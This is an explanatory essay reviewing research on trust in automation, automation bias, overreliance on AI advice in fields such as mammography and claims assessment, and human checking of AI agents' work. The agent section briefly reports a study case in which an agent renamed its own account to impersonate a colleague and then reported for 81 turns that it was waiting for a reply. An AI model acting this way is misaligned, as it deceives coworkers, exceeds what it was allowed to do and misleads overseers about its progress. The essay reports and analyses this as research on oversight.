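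System B fails about ten times in 10,000 hours. An operator who expects one failure in that time overtrusts the system, underestimating its failure rate by a factor of ten, while an operator who expects 100 distrusts it, overestimating the rate by the same factor. Comparing expected with actual failures measures miscalibration directly, which a trust rating can't do.

The estimate is even more informative beside a record of checks. With the costs used earlier, the square-root rule says that B needs a check every 3.2 hours. The same rule also gives the interval that would be best if the operator's own estimate were true. Here are four invented operators:

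| Operator of system B | Failures expected in 10,000 hours | Best interval if the estimate were true | Actual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrusts B | 1 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Has accurate expectations but checks too little | 10 | 3.2 hours | 10 hours |
| Distrusts B but is too busy to check | 100 | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Overtrusts B but follows a rule | 1 | 10 hours | 3.2 hours |

Three of these operators check B every ten hours, about a third as often as they should, so their logs would look identical. The operator who overtrusts B is acting sensibly on a false belief, so showing them B's failure record should help. The operator with accurate expectations already knows the record, so they would learn nothing from it. The busy operator checks B a tenth as often as they should given how often they fear it fails, and needs more time or a colleague's help.

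The comparison works only if the researcher also knows how bad the operator thinks a failure would be. The operator with accurate expectations may believe that an hour of failure does a tenth of the harm it really does. Checking every ten hours would then be the best choice given that belief, and the apparent negligence would be a mistake about consequences. An experimenter can avoid this problem by fixing the penalty for a missed failure and telling participants what it is.

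The system's true failure rate is harder to establish. Ten failures in 10,000 hours are compatible with a long-run average of about five to 18 per 10,000 hours. An operator who expects one failure in that time is clearly overtrusting the system, but one who expects six may be right. If the system has never failed in 10,000 hours, its long-run average could still be as high as three per 10,000 hours, by the rule of three, and nobody can show that an operator who expects none is wrong. Overtrust is therefore hardest to demonstrate in very reliable systems, where people worry about it most.

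Overtrust can also arise without bad reasoning. More than a third of systems like B will run for their first 1,000 hours without a failure, and an operator who has seen only those failure-free hours has some reason to expect fewer failures than the system's true failure rate implies.

Walker and colleagues argue that judging the balance between trust and capability reveals more about how, why and when people use automation than measuring it objectively does. Their argument is fair for driving, where nobody has a failure rate for every combination of road, weather and traffic. But without any figure, it is easy to conclude after a crash that the driver must have trusted the car too much. Walker and colleagues also observe that researchers often interpret a slow response to a failure as overtrust, and a slow response may have many other causes.

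### What the questionnaires measure

Most researchers ask for ratings instead of estimates. The best-known questionnaire, the Trust in Automated Systems Scale, dates from 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system, such as whether they are wary of it or find it dependable, on a seven-point scale. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) notes that such ratings are popular because they are cheap and easy to collect, but that the results of testing a questionnaire can easily stop applying once researchers change parts of it.

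Researchers also disagree about what the answers mean. People's answers to the negative statements often group separately from the rest. Some researchers conclude that distrust is a separate attitude, so a person can both trust and distrust a system. Others see trust and distrust as two ends of one continuum. Walker and colleagues point to evidence for the second view, since people tend to answer negatively worded statements differently whatever the subject.

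A trust scale of this kind concerns one system, whereas the Complacency Potential Rating Scale (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1993) was an attempt to identify people who are likely to become complacent about automation in general. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that four readers cut a pool of 100 statements to 16. Only 12 of the 16 were published, and Merritt and colleagues couldn't obtain the others. One of the published statements is about feeling safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller, and others mention video recorders and library card catalogues.

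Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new statements that name no particular machine. They set many of the statements in busy situations because they expected everyone to say they would monitor carefully with nothing else to do.

| | 1993 scale | 2019 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 16, of which 12 were published | 10 |
| People in the first analysis | 139 | 239 |
| Groups of statements, with internal consistency | Confidence (0.82), reliance (0.85), trust (0.89), safety (0.95) | Using automation to ease workload (0.87), monitoring (0.79) |

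Internal consistency measures how closely people's answers to a group of statements agree, with a maximum of 1. A high value means that the statements measure the same thing, but it does not show that this thing is complacency.

Merritt and colleagues recruited 475 people online and used a random 239 of them for the first analysis. All 475 also rated the 12 published statements from 1993. Three of the four original groups of statements now had poor internal consistency. The four groups scored 0.71 on an index of fit where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.9. Treating all 12 statements as one group, as many researchers do when they add up a total, gave 0.76. The new scale's two groups scored 0.92 when tested on the other 236 people.

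The most useful result is that the new monitoring statements correlated only 0.05 with the 1993 scale, while the new workload statements correlated 0.54 with it. People who think automation is safe and helpful are apparently no more likely than others to think they can leave it unwatched. Researchers who want to predict how people monitor should therefore be wary of the 1993 scale, despite its name.

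Neither scale can measure overtrust, because the statements are about automation in general and researchers have no particular system's record to compare with the answers.

### How well trust predicts monitoring

Lee and See report a study by Singh and co-workers in which, with automation of constant reliability, people with high scores on the 1993 scale caught 53.4 per cent of its failures and those with low scores caught 18.7 per cent. This is the opposite of what we would expect if trust led people to look away. Lee and See compare the result with research on trust between people, in which those who trust readily are no more gullible than others and are better at predicting who deserves it. They suggest, only as a possibility worth testing, that people who trust automation readily may also adjust their trust more when its performance changes.

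Singh and co-workers also found a correlation of −0.42 between scores and monitoring, in the direction the theory predicts, but only among the high scorers. High scorers did better as a group, but within that group monitoring tended to worsen as scores rose. The correlation is weak evidence because it appeared in only part of the sample, and among 20 people chance alone would produce one at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in 15.

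The main result for the 2019 scale is also −0.42, by coincidence. Merritt and colleagues asked people how often they would monitor automation in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car while very busy. Of the scales in the study, the monitoring statements best predicted the answers. The paper is inconsistent about what a high score means, describing high scorers as less complacent in one place and less inclined to monitor in another. The second reading fits the statements better, since one of them is that automation doesn't usually need much attention while it is running.

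Either way, the link is between two sets of answers that the same people gave in one sitting. Someone who has just agreed that automation needs little attention is likely to then say that they wouldn't give it much. Merritt and colleagues call for eye-tracking studies, which would show whether the scale predicts what people do.

Studies that measured actual monitoring have found mixed results. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo reported in 2007 that people who trusted the automation more monitored it less effectively, but the link appeared only when they pooled their data. Pooling can create such a link by itself. Suppose people with unreliable automation rate their trust at about 3 and catch 80 per cent of failures, while people with reliable automation rate it at about 6 and catch 40 per cent. Even if trust is unrelated to detection within each group, combining the groups produces a strong negative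 correlation, because the automation's reliability affects both.

Bagheri and Jamieson, who repeated the 1993 gauge task with an eye tracker, found no clear relationship between trust ratings and monitoring. They had only 24 participants, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Their study is good evidence against a very strong link, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

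The broadest evidence comes from *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), which reviewed studies that measured both how much people trusted automation and how much they depended on it in practice. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so comparing how much two operators trust a system is a poor way to tell which of them depends on it more.

Patton and Wickens separately reviewed experiments that varied the automation's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Some of this gap could be sensible rather than a reluctance to use good automation, because under the square-root rule an operator's checking should change less than their expectations do.

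Driving research has found a stronger link between trust and monitoring. Walker and colleagues describe a study by Sebastian Hergeth and co-workers, who asked drivers of a simulated automated car a single question about trust, recorded how often they glanced up to monitor the car, and found that the two measures were strongly related. A later study also measured skin conductance, which rises when people are tense, and related it to where drivers looked. The link may be stronger in these studies because the drivers could choose how often to look, while a control room operator must follow procedures and watch other systems. This explanation still needs to be tested by varying how freely drivers can choose.

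Results like this have encouraged researchers to use gaze to measure trust. Walker and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2021 review of trust measures by Spencer Kohn and co-workers, list gaze alongside questionnaires, ratings that people adjust continuously with a hand control, skin conductance and brain activity. They object that many of these methods lack objectivity, reliability or validity. Using gaze risks the circular reasoning that Dekker criticised in explanations based on complacency, because a researcher can't infer trust from infrequent glances and then use that trust to explain them. Gaze measures monitoring, and it is evidence about trust only if the researcher has ruled out the other reasons for looking or not looking.

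### Why ratings and looking come apart

Lee and See explain the gap between trust and behaviour with a general psychological model of attitudes. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances permit. Other factors can affect each step. An operator may trust a system but not use it because switching it on takes too long. Another may intend to check a system but never get the chance.

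Workload is the most obvious obstacle. The operator of system B intended to check it but was too busy. People may also leave a display unread because reading it takes effort, such as walking to another room, whether or not they trust it. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and earlier experience alongside trust as influences on how much people depend on automation that is always switched on. Confidence in one's own skill also matters. Someone who doubts a navigation system will still follow it if they doubt their own map-reading more.

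Accountability can lead operators to check a system often even when they trust it. An operator whose manager reviews the log has a reason to check regardless of how likely a failure is. If every operator in a plant follows the same schedule, they all check equally often, so differences in their trust can't predict differences in checking. A researcher who finds no correlation between trust and checking in such a plant can conclude that operators follow the schedule, but not that trust is unimportant, because the same operators might behave very differently when nobody reads the log.

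Imprecise measurement also makes the correlation between trust and monitoring look weaker than it is. Suppose the true correlation is 0.5, but repeat trust questionnaires correlate at only 0.8 with each other and repeat gaze recordings at only 0.5. Researchers should then expect to observe a correlation of about 0.32. Imprecise measurement probably explains some of the low correlations in the literature, though better measurement wouldn't raise them where a rule or a heavy workload determines how often people look.

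Timing can distort the result even more, because many questions about trust are asked after the task. Two people might start with the same trust in an aid that fails once. One notices the failure and afterwards gives the aid a low rating. The other misses it, believes that the aid worked perfectly and gives a high rating. The second person's trust stayed high because they missed the failure, but a researcher may conclude that they missed it because their trust was high.

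In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a group of simulated robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants could spread the robots out to search faster or bring them together to detect survivors more reliably. They answered 14 questions about trust before each session, so failures during that session couldn't affect their ratings. However, these ratings also can't show how trust changes during the session.

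Asking more often would show this, but frequent questions interrupt the work, and may remind people to check a system that they would otherwise have ignored. Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a model that estimates trust between questions from how well the robots perform. In its simplest form, the new level of trust is

a × previous trust + b × performance + a term for conditions

The weights differ above and below a performance threshold, so trust can fall faster after poor results than it recovers after good ones. Williams and colleagues also grouped people whose trust changed in similar ways, so that the model could estimate a new supervisor's trust from fewer questions. Because they fitted the model to self-reported trust, at best it estimates what a supervisor would have answered. Finding out whether the supervisor was looking would require a separate record of checks.

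## Following wrong advice: automation bias and overreliance on AI

An operator who watches a pump controller has to decide when to look at it. A radiologist whose software has marked a shadow on a scan doesn't face that decision, because the case is already on the screen with a suggested answer. Checking such advice means examining the evidence behind one recommendation. People can skip the check, or they can make it and still follow a recommendation that the evidence contradicts.

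In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka began to study what they called automation bias, which is using an automated cue in place of one's own search for information. It leads to two kinds of error. A pharmacist makes an error of omission by failing to notice a dangerous combination of drugs when the pharmacy's software gives no warning, and an error of commission by dispensing ten times the right dose when the software recommends it.

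### Pilots and students with a fallible aid

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes went wrong. When a message falsely reported an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down, even though the other engine instruments looked normal. When explaining their decisions afterwards, the pilots tended to remember signs of trouble that had not been there, much as some students in the AutoCAMS experiments misremembered readings they had opened.

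Shutting down the engine is easier to defend than the false memories, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engine, whereas a fire may destroy the aircraft. If ignoring a real fire is 100 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, a pilot should shut down the engine whenever the chance of a fire is above about 1 per cent. But the false memories suggest that the pilots had not weighed the normal readings against the warning at all.

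In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and indicated which button to press, and the other half worked without it. The students with the aid knew that it was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave wrong instructions six times.

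Students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65 per cent of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.7 for the unaided students. On the 88 events where the aid was right, they scored 83.0 and the unaided students 71.9. On the other 12, they scored 5.6 and the unaided students 11.8. Each mistake by the aid therefore lowered the score about four times as much as each correct announcement raised it. At those rates, the aid would help as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five, although people might follow it less readily if it made mistakes that often.

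Overtrust doesn't easily explain these errors. The aid announced 94 per cent of events. Students afterwards estimated 81 per cent on average, yet they had still followed the aid when it was wrong. Students who thought it made more mistakes did make fewer errors themselves, but that may be because they had noticed more of its mistakes. Errors of commission correlated most strongly (0.66) with students' agreement that the aid let them "off-load responsibility".

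If handing over responsibility is the problem, holding people accountable might help. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors than students who were not accountable. Professional pilots may have little to gain from such an instruction because their job already makes them accountable.

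In another of Skitka's experiments, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. The second member of each pair helped to monitor the display while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made about as many errors as the students working alone. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one made a reliable difference. Training that described automation bias reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce errors of omission. This makes sense, because people can check a wrong instruction, but when the system gives no instruction they have no reason to look at that moment.

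### Mammograms with a computer's marks

Breast screening has produced some of the best evidence on automation bias outside aviation. From the late 1990s, many clinics used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 film readers 60 cases, half of them with cancer. They chose the cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. They later gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the software's output. The readers with the software found fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had failed to mark.

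The two groups took part in separate studies, so they may have differed in skill. But Patient Care's *Mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* describes another comparison with a similar result. Of the cancers the software marked, doctors found 83.1 per cent with its help and 82.7 per cent without it. Of those it left unmarked, they found 30.1 per cent with the software and 37.4 per cent without it. At these rates, doctors would find more cancers with the software only if it marked more than 18 for every one it missed.

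An average can hide such effects. In a British trial, 50 readers examined 180 mammograms with and without the software. A standard analysis found no net effect, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed the data by reader skill and case difficulty. With the software, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers, but the six most skilled readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult ones. Six readers is a small group, and the researchers found this pattern by searching the data rather than by predicting it.

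Experts also followed wrong suggestions in a more recent experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
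|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying these figures directly to clinics, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made many of them wrong. The radiologists also never rated the mammograms without a suggestion. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate correctly anyway, so the advice may not explain the whole drop.

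### Why a biased reader can be part of a better team

These results seem to conflict with a large Swedish trial that found clear benefits from AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

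Radiologists with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of the women who didn't have cancer. An earlier analysis found that the AI reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent.

*AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) reports that screening found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. In about the next two years, doctors diagnosed cancers that screening had missed, 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Radiologists with AI therefore found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Many of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still be valuable, but it raises the detection percentage more than it reduces missed cancers. There were 12 per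 cent fewer later cancers with AI, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more.

The trial is good evidence that screening with this AI works at least as well as screening by two radiologists and takes less work. But it doesn't show how radiologists respond when the AI is wrong. The following invented figures for 1,000 cancers come close to the trial's two detection rates, even though the radiologists in the example are clearly biased.

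| | Number of cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer | 850 | 680 | 765 |
| AI doesn't mark it | 150 | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 805 |

Of the 60 unmarked cancers that readers would have found without the AI, they now miss 20. But they find 85 others that they would have missed, so the women as a group are better off. A hospital that stopped using the AI because of the bias would find 65 fewer cancers. A hospital that kept it could find even more if readers searched the unmarked areas as carefully as they would without the AI.

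Readers can instead be sceptical of an AI, and the team can perform worse. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists review first readings of 220 women's mammograms, some by an AI and some by other radiologists. The odds that a reviewer corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Reviewers also did better when they knew whether the first reader was a person or an AI.

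Yet the final decisions were right 80.8 per cent of the time when the AI read first, and 85.0 per cent when a person did. The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists, and the reviewers corrected only some of them. For example, they corrected 63 per cent of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 per cent of those about benign masses. The team's accuracy depends on both the quality of the advice and what people do with it, so we can't judge either from the final result alone.

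### Counting accepted errors

The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong advice that people accept. In Skitka's study, students accepted about 65 per cent. Researchers can calculate this share whenever they know which advice was wrong, but it also counts mistakes that people would have made without the advice.

In 2023 Max Schemmer and co-workers proposed two rates that avoid this. People first give their own answer, then see the AI's advice, then give a final answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. The ideal is 100 per cent for both.

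Suppose a claims assessor judges whether each of 100 insurance claims is fraudulent. Alone, the assessor gets 70 right, the AI gets 80 right, and their mistakes are independent of each other. The cases then divide as follows:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor right at first | 56 | 14 |
| Assessor wrong at first | 24 | 6 |

The assessor switches to the AI's answer in 18 of the 24 cases where the AI would help (75 per cent) and keeps their own answer in five of the 14 where it would mislead (36 per cent). Where the two agree, the assessor keeps the shared answer. The final answer is therefore right in 56 + 18 + 5 = 79 cases.

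The assessor ends up with the AI's wrong answer in 15 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, so the simplest measure gives 75 per cent. But in six of those 15 cases, the assessor had already made the same mistake. Even if the assessor had ignored the AI completely, they would still appear to accept 30 per cent of its wrong advice.

Measuring Schemmer's rates requires people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which may change how they respond to it. Zana Buçinca and co-workers found in 2021 that designs which force people to think, such as making them decide before they see the AI's answer, reduced overreliance. A researcher who asks for a first answer may therefore find less overreliance than occurs in ordinary use. The rates also depend on few cases. Five out of 14 is compatible with a true rate from 13 to 65 per cent.

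### When accepting everything is best

Two rates also don't determine how much weight to give each one. For example, an assessor who accepts all the advice switches in all 24 helpful cases and holds firm in none of the 14 misleading ones.

| What the assessor does | Claims judged correctly | Wrong advice accepted | Switches when the AI would help | Holds firm when it would mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
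| Ignores the AI | 70 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Follows it in 27 of 38 disagreements, as above | 79 | 75% | 75% | 36% |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The assessor who ignores the AI scores best on the simplest measure and the one who accepts all its advice scores worst, but ranking them by the number of correct judgements reverses the order.

If the assessor cannot tell which advice is wrong, the best policy is to accept all of it, because the AI is right in 24 of the 38 cases (63 per cent) where the assessor and the AI disagree. All 20 of the AI's errors still get through, and under the simplest measure, each one counts as overreliance.

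In 2024, Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman proposed a way to deal with this. They compare a person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how far to trust it. They then work out how well the ideal decision-maker could do if it followed the AI exactly as often as the person does. The amount by which this restriction lowers the ideal decision-maker's performance is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. If the person does worse than the restricted ideal, the difference is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

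If the claim files contain enough evidence to settle every disagreement, an ideal assessor would follow the AI in exactly the 24 disagreements where it is right, and would judge 94 claims correctly. If the ideal assessor had to follow the AI 27 times, as the real one did, three of those decisions would be mistakes, leaving 91 correct. The real assessor judges 79 correctly. Of the 15 extra errors, three come from following the AI too often and 12 from following it on the wrong claims. Teaching this assessor to read the files would therefore help much more than telling them to trust the AI less.

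If the files contain no useful evidence, the ideal assessor accepts all the AI's advice and gets 80 claims right. Someone who follows the AI in 27 of the 38 disagreements, chosen at random, gets 77 right on average, three fewer, because they rely on it too little. The same 27 acceptances would be too many if the evidence were good, so a count of accepted advice can't distinguish overreliance from underreliance without working out what the person could have known.

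In practice the evidence is usually somewhere in between, and a little can be enough to improve on the AI's judgements. If the assessor feels sure about ten of the disagreements and is right in seven of them, overruling the AI in those ten and accepting it elsewhere gives 84 correct judgements, more than either could achieve alone. Overruling helps only if the assessor is right in more than half of the cases chosen, which is hard because the AI is right in most disagreements.

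This benchmark is the fairest of the measures, but it requires researchers to know how informative the evidence is. It also compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows from the start how often the AI is right. Real people have to learn that, so some of the loss the calculation attributes to poor reliance may come from unavoidable inexperience.

### What a check of the advice costs

The claims example treats reading the file as free. If a check takes time, a person may sensibly skip it, as some of the AutoCAMS students may have done. A check is worthwhile when

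chance that the advice is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, a check catches 60 per cent of its mistakes, and each uncaught mistake wastes 20 minutes. Checking then saves an average of 2.4 minutes per case, before subtracting the time the check takes. The user should therefore accept the advice unchecked if a check takes three minutes, but should check every time if the software cuts that to one minute by highlighting the relevant page.

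Helena Vasconcelos and co-workers tested this cost-benefit account in 2023. Earlier studies had found that explaining an AI's advice often failed to reduce overreliance, and some researchers had concluded that overreliance was unavoidable in human thinking. The team suspected that people ignored explanations when reading them was no easier than doing the task. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to verify. People also accepted wrong advice less often when a correct answer earned more money.

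Overreliance changed with pay and effort, so it can't be only a fixed bias. People in the experiments responded to both in the expected direction, as the radar operators and dial-watchers did, but a person can do that and still check far too little. Everyone can also see how to check the answer to a maze, whereas a patient reading medical advice may have no idea how to check it.

People may also misjudge the chance that the advice is wrong. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had people review software that located objects in pictures. Those who corrected its boxes by hand judged it less accurate than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Participants thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed. In a similar task with text, where the corrections were partly a matter of opinion, participants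 thought it was getting better. According to the cost-benefit account, people in the first task would check more over time and people in the second would check less, though neither would have good reason to.

Even a person with accurate beliefs may check less than an employer would want. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task alone, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and check the result. In one example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. The worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12.

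Suppose that doing the task by hand also takes 2 units of the worker's effort, and that the worker is poor at spotting the AI's errors. Working by hand is then worth 2.5 units to the worker and handing the task over unchecked is worth 3.1, so the worker hands it over. The employer, who bears only 30 per cent of the burden of effort in this illustration, gets 4.9 units instead of the 6.9 it would get if the worker did the task by hand. A worker who is good at spotting errors would hand the task over and check the result, raising the success rate to about 80 per cent and the employer's gain to 8.6.

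The change can be abrupt. If working by hand takes 1.3 units of effort, the poor checker does every task by hand, but at 1.5 units the same worker hands every task to the software. Huang and colleagues show that such jumps don't depend on these particular numbers. An employer who saw checking drop sharply after a small improvement in the software might blame complacency, even though the worker had chosen sensibly given those incentives. Training the worker to spot errors better, or making the worker bear a larger share of the loss, might change that choice, but a warning about bias would not.

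The model leaves out habits, fatigue and false memories, so it can't explain why the pilots remembered signs of a fire that were never there. It shows only that people without a bias can still rely on AI more than is good for their employer.

### Advice from language models

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that language models make overreliance more likely. The models write fluently and confidently whether they are right or wrong, often agree with what the user already thinks, and are good at so many things that users may not notice where they are weak. In one case the paper cites, lawyers filed a court brief with six precedents that a language model had made up. The cost-benefit account does little to justify their failure to check, since looking up six cases takes much less time than dealing with the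 consequences.

To see how common such incidents are, Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 reports from a public database of AI incidents. They counted a case as overreliance if all three models agreed that people had used an AI system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". Overreliance made up a sustained share of the incidents over the past decade. But the database contains only cases that went wrong, and the researchers did not say how much verification would have been adequate. Moray and Inagaki found the same gap in the complacency experiments.

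In a 2025 experiment, Ihsan Qazi and co-workers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from the language model GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, but those given the errors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases were about 24 percentage points lower. Later models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the experiment tested how doctors respond to a mistake, and rarer mistakes give them less reason to check.

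In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and co-workers, 308 people answered questions with the help of a language model. When the model added an explanation, people relied more on its answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In the terms of Guo and co-workers, explanations mostly changed how much people relied on the model, while sources and visible contradictions gave them a way to tell good answers from bad. A claim with a source is also easier to check than one without, as long as the source is real.

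All of these measures are harder to apply when the advice is text. Suppose a model summarises a patient's records in ten statements, nine of them right and one with the wrong dose of a drug. A doctor who accepts the summary has accepted one piece of wrong advice if the researcher counts summaries, but nine right pieces and one wrong one if the researcher counts statements. Counting statements is more informative, but to calculate Schemmer's rates, the researcher would need the doctor's first answer on all ten. When someone asks a model whether to change careers, there may be no correct answer to compare with the advice, so a researcher can record that the person followed it but not whether they should have.

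## Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task itself, rather than giving advice for the user to act on. It works in many steps, choosing a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. In 2026, agents browse websites, run commands, edit files and write much of the code at some software companies.

People check this work at several points. Many agents wait for someone's approval before taking a risky action, such as deleting files. Agents also leave a trace, a record of their steps that the user can read during the task or afterwards. Programmers review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code, before merging them into the main version.

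### What counts as a check

An operator can check an agent's work by reading the command, opening the web page from which the agent took a price, or running the code on a new input. Clicking "approve" is not a check in itself. Reading the agent's own summary is more like reading the GPS coordinates on the *Royal Majesty*, because the summary comes from the system that may have made the mistake.

An agent's failure rate depends on whether we count actions or tasks. If an agent gets each action right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 50-action task without an error only 61 per cent of the time. Someone who approves single actions will see about one in 100 go wrong and someone who reviews finished tasks about two in five, so they can have different but accurate expectations of the same agent.

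One early error can make the rest of an agent's work wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to find where the error began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A person reading the trace partway through might have acted on it. The sample contains only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents fail or correct themselves.

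Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The waiting was like a failure of system C, which lasts until someone checks, so one check at any point would have ended it. The renaming took effect at once, so only a check beforehand could have prevented it. Stopping the agent later would not have reversed it.

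Whether to read an action before approving it depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that one action in 100 is wrong, reading an action takes 30 seconds, and the reviewer recognises 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Reading then saves time on average only if the reviewer would lose more than about 83 minutes to a mistake. A reviewer can sensibly approve an edit unread if it takes five minutes to undo, but not the deletion of a customer database. As in the model by Huang and colleagues, the effort of checking and the harm from mistakes can be enough to explain why someone checks very little.

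### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of merging twice as many pull requests each, with the help of AI. The company reached this goal after ten months, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

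Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
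| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, even though their share of all reviews fell from 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had time for a fixed amount of close reading and to have approved much of the rest without it, so the fall need not mean that they grew more careless. Some silent approvals may also have followed a careful reading, but it is impossible to tell which from the company's records.

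There is no obvious sign that more errors got through. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss any defect that nobody has noticed. The reviewers may have become complacent, or they may have been checking more than necessary before. To tell which, we would need to know how many defects human and AI reviewers each catch, and how much harm the missed ones do.

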